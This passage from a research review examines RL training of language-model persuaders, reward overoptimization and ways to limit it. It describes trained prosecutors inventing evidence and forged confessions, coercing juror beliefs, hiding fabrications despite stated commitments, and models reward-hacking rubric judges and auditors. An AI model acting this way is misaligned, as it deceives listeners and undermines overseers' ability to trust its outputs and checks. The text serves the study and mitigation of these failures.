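Cheng and You take the improvement with unfamiliar listeners as a sign that the persuader learned more than the quirks of one model, but the gains are small. On a scale whose ends are six points apart, training added 0.17 points with the Llama listener, while DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, moved the same listener by 1.27 points with no persuasion training. Measured by score gained, this is much lighter optimization than in the courtroom game.

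They also report that RL taught the model to include more information and to be better calibrated. In one of their supporting examples, the claim is that ice melts when sufficiently heated. The untrained model gave a short, accurate explanation, and the listener stayed neutral. The trained model wrote several paragraphs about hydrogen bonds, impurities and pressure, and the listener leaned toward agreeing. But the trained model supported this true claim partly with a false one, that the melting point gradually increases as the ice gets hotter.

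Cheng and You's analysis of strategies would not catch made-up evidence. They had a language model pick the three main strategies in each transcript from a list of eight, which included evidence, credibility, emotion and scarcity. It picked evidence, credibility and impact most often. The list has no category for deception, and the model didn't check whether the evidence was real, so an invented study would count as "evidence". Their theory rules out lying. They told the listener in its prompt that the sender uses information objectively, but they did nothing comparable to stop the sender from making things up.

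In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026), Liu, Shen and colleagues got much larger gains. They gave a model listener a hidden personality with a particular reason for resisting, such as a firm belief, a threat to its identity, a dislike of pressure or mixed feelings. Qwen3-4B then tried to talk it into something specific, for example adopting a hospital's new protocol for treating sepsis. After every reply, the researchers put three yes-or-no questions to a copy of the listener, asking whether it felt understood, whether the persuader was persuasive and whether it was becoming more open to the proposal. If B is the average of the listener's probability of "yes" minus its probability of "no", the reward for turn t was

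(Bₜ − Bₜ₋₁)/2.

The model received a further reward at the end, from +3 for full acceptance to −3 for rejection, and a judge of its strategy could add or subtract up to 2 points. The method, PROBE-RPO, gives half weight to the reward for the turns.

| Persuader | Full acceptance | Conditional acceptance | No decision | Rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before RL | 5.0% | 25.0% | 65.8% | 4.2% |
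| RL on final outcome and strategy | 35.8% | 20.8% | 39.2% | 4.2% |
| PROBE-RPO | 52.5% | 20.8% | 17.5% | 9.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no extra training | 25.8% | 35.8% | 31.7% | 6.7% |

Roughly 80 percent of the trained model's opening messages contained questions about the listener's concerns. Later messages offered detailed plans and requested a commitment. The model also persuaded listeners it had not trained against, reaching full acceptance in 75 percent of conversations with GPT-5.6 Luna and 45 percent with Claude Haiku 4.5.

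This is the best evidence here that RL can fit an argument more closely to its listener, but both the reward and the prompt encouraged this. Every persuader's prompt included advice to diagnose first, and the judge gave credit for asking about concerns before arguing, although Liu and colleagues say the model learned to diagnose first and act later without explicit instruction about the phases of a conversation. RL seems to have taught a small model to follow good advice that it had previously followed badly.

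The same experiments include a case of overoptimization. When the researchers gave the turn-by-turn reward full weight, the best version of the model made listeners feel as understood and open as PROBE-RPO did, but only 30.0 percent fully accepted. With further training this fell to 25.0 and then 17.5 percent, although acceptance in the training conversations rose over the last part of that period. The individual figures are rough because there were only 120 scenarios, but the reward for feeling persuaded had stopped tracking whether listeners were persuaded.

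Liu and colleagues checked for reward hacking, but not for deception. They tested whether the judge's score rose along with the outcome reward, but the judge scored diagnosis, fit and adaptability, not honesty. When measuring how often the model offered evidence, they counted "concrete figures, results, or documented precedent" without checking whether these existed. They say their environment includes metrics for detecting manipulation, but they don't use them in their analysis of the trained model.

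The omission matters because the listener was instructed that a vague promise does not resolve a concern, while concrete evidence or an adjusted request can. Spelling out who would do what, and by when, was the tactic most strongly associated with acceptance, with an increase of about 16 percentage points. In one conversation, a lab manager won over a reluctant scientist with a 30-day plan that involved no forms or committees. The plan might have been an excellent compromise or a promise the manager had no power to keep, but the persuader received the same reward either way.

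These two studies therefore don't contradict the courtroom results. Wei and colleagues counted exploits but didn't measure whether honest arguments improved, while the other researchers looked for better tactics without fact-checking the arguments. Tailoring an argument to the listener can also make a fabrication more effective. In the theft case, the prosecutor forged a confession after the juror said the case lacked one.

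### What a model listener rewards

This kind of training could gain little from a perfectly rational listener. Under a condition in Cheng and You's theory called Bayes plausibility, a listener who starts with an accurate probability and knows how the persuader chooses what to reveal must, on average, end at that same probability. Strong evidence raises the probability in some cases, and its absence lowers it in others. A juror who correctly starts at 10 percent should therefore end at 10 percent on average, whereas the stubborn juror ended at 96 percent.

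Perhaps most of these defendants were guilty, and the juror's initial estimate of the probability of guilt was far too low. But the juror also believed a lot of evidence that did not exist. The reward was the same for correcting a mistaken belief as for creating one.

Models may be especially easy to mislead in this way. In their 2026 paper *Learning to persuade exposes how easily LLMs abandon correct beliefs*, Bozdag, Acikgoz and colleagues also trained persuaders against other models. A persuader will earn reward for misleading a listener that easily gives up correct beliefs, so a rise in the listener's belief is weak evidence that the persuader gave good reasons.

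Some of the courtroom tactics would probably work on people too. A forged confession persuades anyone who believes it is real, so it is an audience exploit. Belief coercion is less certain to work on people. The juror had to state its belief as a single number, so a prosecutor who announced that guilt was now over 90 percent was practically giving it the answer. People might ignore or resent such a statement, in which case it would be a scorer exploit. The surveillance video is probably a scorer exploit too, since few people would believe that one existed for a trial held before the First World War.

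Using a model as the listener may also have shaped the evidence the prosecutors invented. Chen and colleagues found that models judging persuasion give more weight than people do to signs of credibility and less to emotional engagement. The trained prosecutors' forged evidence was full of such signs, including experts, official records and precise times. Training against human jurors might have produced fewer forged documents, such as bank statements, and more emotional appeals.

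Wei and colleagues tested their prosecutor models on a second juror, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and found similar trade-offs between persuasion and misaligned tactics, so the prosecutors had not just learned one model's quirks. But the test can't rule out that they learned a weakness many models share, and the researchers acknowledge that their jurors may not respond as people do.

The same model served as both juror and auditor, but this is less of a problem than it sounds. In the main runs, the auditor's findings did not affect the reward, so the prosecutor had no incentive to fool it. The auditor could also see the evidence list, which the juror could not. The two roles could still share blind spots, for example about which distortions of a witness's words are serious.

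A larger gap is that the human check of the auditor included no games from the models that RL had trained on belief change alone, and the count of more than six inventions per game came from those models. The check covered 30 games from untrained models and from models trained with a penalty for misaligned tactics. Doctoral students agreed with 95 percent of the auditor's verdicts on these games, and agreement corrected for chance was 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect. However, they saw the auditor's verdicts before giving their own, which tends to raise agreement.

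## Whether less pressure or a different reward prevents exploits

Wei and colleagues trained their prosecutors heavily and rewarded them almost entirely for changing beliefs. Either could explain the forged confessions. If the amount of training caused them, gentler optimization should keep a persuader honest whatever the reward. If the reward caused them, a better one should keep the persuader honest even through a long run.

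### Ways to optimize less

The simplest ways to reduce the pressure are to rank fewer drafts or to stop training early. Another way is to add a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from the base model. Gao and colleagues varied this penalty in their RL runs and found that it acted like early stopping. It made the run settle sooner, but the gold score still depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point. At the same distance, the penalized models had higher proxy scores with no measurable improvement in gold score, so the penalty widened the gap between predicted and real quality. They caution that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

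A *quantilizer* fixes the limit in advance. It ranks the options by score and picks at random from a top fraction, such as the best twelfth, instead of taking the best one. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presents the idea as Jessica Taylor's safer alternative to maximizing. It illustrates the danger with an AI system that tries to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash.

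A quantilizer that picks at random from the top twelfth of drafts makes any draft at most 12 times as likely as it was in the base model. Its appeals can therefore do at most 12 times as much harm on average as the base model's, however wrong the scores are. Best-of-12 has the same limit, but best-of-10,000 raises it to 10,000, while a quantilizer can rank 10,000 drafts and keep it at 12.

Another option is soft best-of-n, which picks a draft at random but favours those with higher scores. Aminian and colleagues show in theory and in experiments that this method reduces overoptimization, especially when the reward model is poor. In the rare-clincher example, ordinary best-of-10,000 picks a draft with the invented hospital study 99.9 percent of the time. Soft best-of-10,000 picks one only about 17 percent of the time if each extra point of score makes a draft about 2.7 times as likely to be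 chosen.

### Refreshing the reward model

The residents could also keep optimizing but periodically test the latest appeals on readers and retrain their reward model on the results. Its training data would then include the kind of appeal that the language model now writes.

Gao and colleagues' RL formula predicts how much this should help. Suppose a run covers a total distance d, the square root of the KL divergence, in k equal rounds. Each round adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) to the gold score, so the total is

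R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Refreshing adds βd log k but does not reduce losses that α already reflects, such as selection for lucky noise. The derivation assumes that α and β are constant across rounds and that the distances sum. Under those assumptions, the best achievable gain is proportional to k, so four rounds would quadruple it, which is hard to believe. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail once the rounds become too short.

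Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the experiment on a small scale, with a language model of 410 million parameters and a gold model of 7 billion that supplied new comparisons for 1,000 instructions in each of four rounds. Overoptimization shrank from round to round, but for most methods improvement slowed after the third, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth with every design. Keeping the comparisons from every round worked much better than the alternatives. Restarting from the original model each round was more robust than continuing from earlier rounds' models, which often failed to recover from early overoptimization.

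For persuasion, retraining the reward model helps against scorer exploits but not against audience exploits. If readers believe the invented hospital study, retraining on their answers makes the reward model better at predicting how well invented studies persuade, so it still rewards them.

### Exploits that are already common

A smaller n, quantilizers and smoothing all limit how much more often an exploit appears than in the base model. This protects well against an exploit that appears once in a million drafts, but poorly against the misleading anecdote in the earlier example, which appeared in 30 percent of drafts and added 1 point to the score.

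A quantilizer that picks from the top twelfth would send the anecdote 72 percent of the time, slightly more often than best-of-12. Even picking from the top half would raise its share to 46 percent. Soft best-of-n, with the same weighting as before and many drafts, would send it 54 percent of the time. Without any optimization, 30 percent of appeals would still use the anecdote, and the residents would lose the better reasons that selection had found.

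The courtroom models also invented claims before any RL, so stopping RL early would have reduced the number of invented claims but not eliminated them. Lowering the rate below its starting level requires changing the base model or the reward.

### Changing what the prosecutor learns from

Wei and colleagues first tried to reduce the prosecutors' use of misaligned strategies without changing the reward. They defined all 42 strategies in the prompt and forbade the 11 misaligned ones. Before RL, this cut the number of misaligned strategies per game by 6.2 percent for Qwen3-4B and 13.8 percent for Qwen3-8B.

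They also fine-tuned the models on 614 transcripts in which the auditor had found no misaligned tactics. Training on the models' own transcripts gave reductions of 19.2 and 27.2 percent, while training on transcripts from OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini gave reductions of 45.1 and 16.4 percent.

Then the researchers trained these models for 100 steps on belief change alone, and the misaligned tactics quickly came back, though the models that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini used fewer of them than the others at the same step. In one game, Qwen3-4B's reasoning included a list of the forbidden strategies and a commitment to make no false claims, but its argument included a date and a history for a letter that appear nowhere in the evidence. The argument also placed the letter a week before the assault, although the date in the argument was only two days before it.

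Changing the reward had a more lasting effect. The researchers subtracted 0.3 for each misaligned strategy the auditor found in a game, and trained for 200 steps with the guidance still in the prompt. Complete success with the stubborn juror earns at most 0.9, so three such strategies would cancel that reward.

| Starting point | Model | Fall in misaligned strategies | Rise in belief shift |
|---|---|---|---|
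| Guidance only | Qwen3-4B | 56.7% | 27.3% |
| Guidance only | Qwen3-8B | 55.3% | 26.0% |
| Guidance and GPT-5.4-mini's transcripts | Qwen3-4B | 72.1% | 31.0% |
| Guidance and GPT-5.4-mini's transcripts | Qwen3-8B | 60.5% | 48.5% |

These models trained for twice as long as those rewarded only for belief change, yet they used far fewer misaligned strategies. This is hard to explain if longer training causes such strategies.

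The penalized runs also shifted beliefs less, however, so some of the improvement in honesty may come from persuading less. With the ordinary prompt and no penalty, 100 steps had raised the belief shift by about 76 percent for Qwen3-4B and 132 percent for Qwen3-8B. To compare models that persuade about equally well, Wei and colleagues plotted misaligned strategies against belief shift. Combining guidance, GPT-5.4-mini's transcripts and the penalty gave the best trade-off, comparable to those of GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5.

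The transcripts probably helped because they showed the models good tactics, whereas a penalty only discourages bad ones. Wei and colleagues suspect that models given only guidance explored too few effective honest strategies. Learning from their own clean transcripts gave the models little advantage once the penalty was in place, so they seem to have needed examples of better arguments than they could already write.

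### Why coercion fell more than distortion

Most of the reduction was in coercive strategies, such as telling the juror what to believe. Distortive strategies, such as inventing evidence, were harder to remove.

The reward formula may explain this. A tactic that draws a penalty of 0.3 increases the total reward only if it raises the juror's belief by more than 30 percentage points. Announcing that guilt is now over 90 percent is unlikely to do that, but a forged confession might. In the theft case, the juror's belief was 45 percent after the first round, so a forgery that raised it to 90 percent would gain 0.45 and lose 0.3 to the penalty.

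The penalty also applies only once per strategy in each game, so after the prosecutor's first invented claim, five more add no further penalty. Penalizing each claim separately would fix this, though it might also make the model try new arguments even less often.

Wei and colleagues also tested whether a prosecutor would stop inventing evidence if it could recognize inventions. During RL, they trained the models to tell real evidence from invented evidence. The examples included reworded real items and real items with one detail changed, so that the models couldn't rely on length or style. The models became nearly perfect at spotting fabrications, but the number of misaligned strategies per game hardly changed. By contrast, the penalty reduced misaligned strategies without significantly improving detection. Some of the inventions may have begun as honest confusion, as the earlier tests suggested,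 but inventing evidence was still rewarded after the models learned to recognize it.

### A direct comparison from medicine

The courtroom experiments all used the same weak KL penalty, so they can't show whether a stronger penalty would have worked as well as a new reward. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) makes that comparison for medical advice. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B using rubrics, which are checklists of what a good answer should contain. A judge model marks each item, and the reward is usually a weighted sum of the marks.

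The table shows two scores. Coverage is the score on this kind of checklist, and appropriateness is the score on criteria written by physicians and never used in training. A language model applied both sets of criteria.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with a tighter length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
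| Same items, in groups that must all hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same items, judged as a whole | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric, the researchers' own method | 36.8 | 35.0 |

A weighted sum can give as much reward for a reminder to drink water as for a correct decision about whether the patient needs emergency care. The trained model answered the message "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for that case.

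The researchers could predict the problem before training by editing the untrained model's answers and scoring them again. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. The residents could run the same test by adding an invented statistic to an honest appeal and checking how much the predicted persuasion rises.

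A strong enough KL penalty restored appropriateness, but only by bringing the model back toward its untrained state on both measures. Training would have had to stop very early to avoid the decline, because in a repeat of the experiment appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 of 300 steps.

Changing how the items were combined recovered about a third of the loss, while the model's coverage kept improving. ProRubric also rewrites each group and adds conditions that void it, such as delaying urgent care. Under ProRubric, appropriateness fell more slowly and by less, but it still dropped from 50.3 at step 50 to 35.3 at the end of training.

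Wei and colleagues' penalty has the same weakness as the weighted sum, because a large enough gain in belief can outweigh the penalty for a forgery. The alternative is a veto, under which a game with any invented claim earns nothing. That may be hard to learn from. When the medical researchers merged all their criteria into a single group, the answers in about two thirds of the sets that training compares received identical rewards, so the model couldn't learn which answers were better. A prosecutor that invented something in nearly every game would have the same problem, so it would probably need to train first on demonstrations without invented claims.

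### The auditor as another target

The main objection to penalties is that a model's output determines when they apply. That output is another proxy, and strong optimization may find exploits that the model fails to detect.

The anecdote example shows how misleading the results could be. Suppose an auditor takes 2 points off every draft in which it spots the anecdote. If it spots all of them, best-of-12 cuts the anecdote's share from 30 percent to about 6, and ranking more drafts cuts it further. Now suppose the auditor always misses half of the anecdotes because of how they are worded. Best-of-12 then raises the true share from 30 to 47 percent, nearly all of it anecdotes the auditor misses, while the share it detects falls from 15 percent to under 2.

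Something like this could be happening in the courtroom, where the same model played the juror, applied the penalty and counted the tactics afterwards. The human check of the auditor offers some reassurance, but the penalized models it covered were from step 100, halfway through their run. The auditor also doesn't count unjustified conclusions as inventions, so a prosecutor could give up forged confessions and rely on insinuation instead.

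Research on rubrics gives better evidence of how often judges fail during training. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer medical and science questions, using either a weak or a strong judge. At regular intervals, they asked three leading models whether the answers met the rubric items that the judge had newly begun to credit. With the weak judge, the share of these items that all three models rejected rose during training from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent and showed no upward trend. A stronger judge therefore helps a great deal, but it still makes mistakes that training can reward.

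A model may learn to exploit a judge's bias sooner when the behaviour it rewards is more compatible with good work. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a judge artificial biases, such as a bonus for certain words or for self-praise. Their model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings. In one task, it took up the favoured words at about step 116 and self-praise at about step 478. Early in training, the odds of using the favoured words were slightly higher in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones, but the odds of self-praise were about half as high in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones.

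Six runs are not many, but the pattern fits the Price equation, under which a trait can spread because it accompanies good answers. Wang and colleagues suspect that the favoured feature was too rare in the other two settings for the model to discover. In persuasion, good appeals often cite precise figures, so it would be especially dangerous if an auditor couldn't tell real figures from invented ones.

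Several groups have tried to make such judges harder to exploit. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, ignored a random selection of the rubric's items at each training step, so that no shortcut would earn a reward every time. Without dropout, a stronger judge's score for medical answers peaked at about step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 16.4 points from its peak when the researchers dropped about half the items, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a method that repairs faulty rubrics before RL starts.

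Mahmoud and colleagues offer a way to tell when to stop training. They have the model write answers with the rubric, then measure how much less probable those answers are for the model without it. This difference shrinks as the model learns the rubric. With the weak judge, it stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of the point where the three leading models' scores peaked. The training judge's score did not indicate when to stop.

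Even a judge that applies a rubric accurately can reward worse answers if the rubric is incomplete. After training with the strong judge on medical questions, the three leading models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4 percent when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and much less concise. About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should include, and less than 9 percent to errors and other things it should avoid.

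Wei and colleagues' penalty covers only things to avoid, so it would not encourage padding in the same way. But as Mahmoud and colleagues point out, nobody can list every way for a text to mislead. The true but one-sided story of the injured child, for example, could pass all 11 checks.
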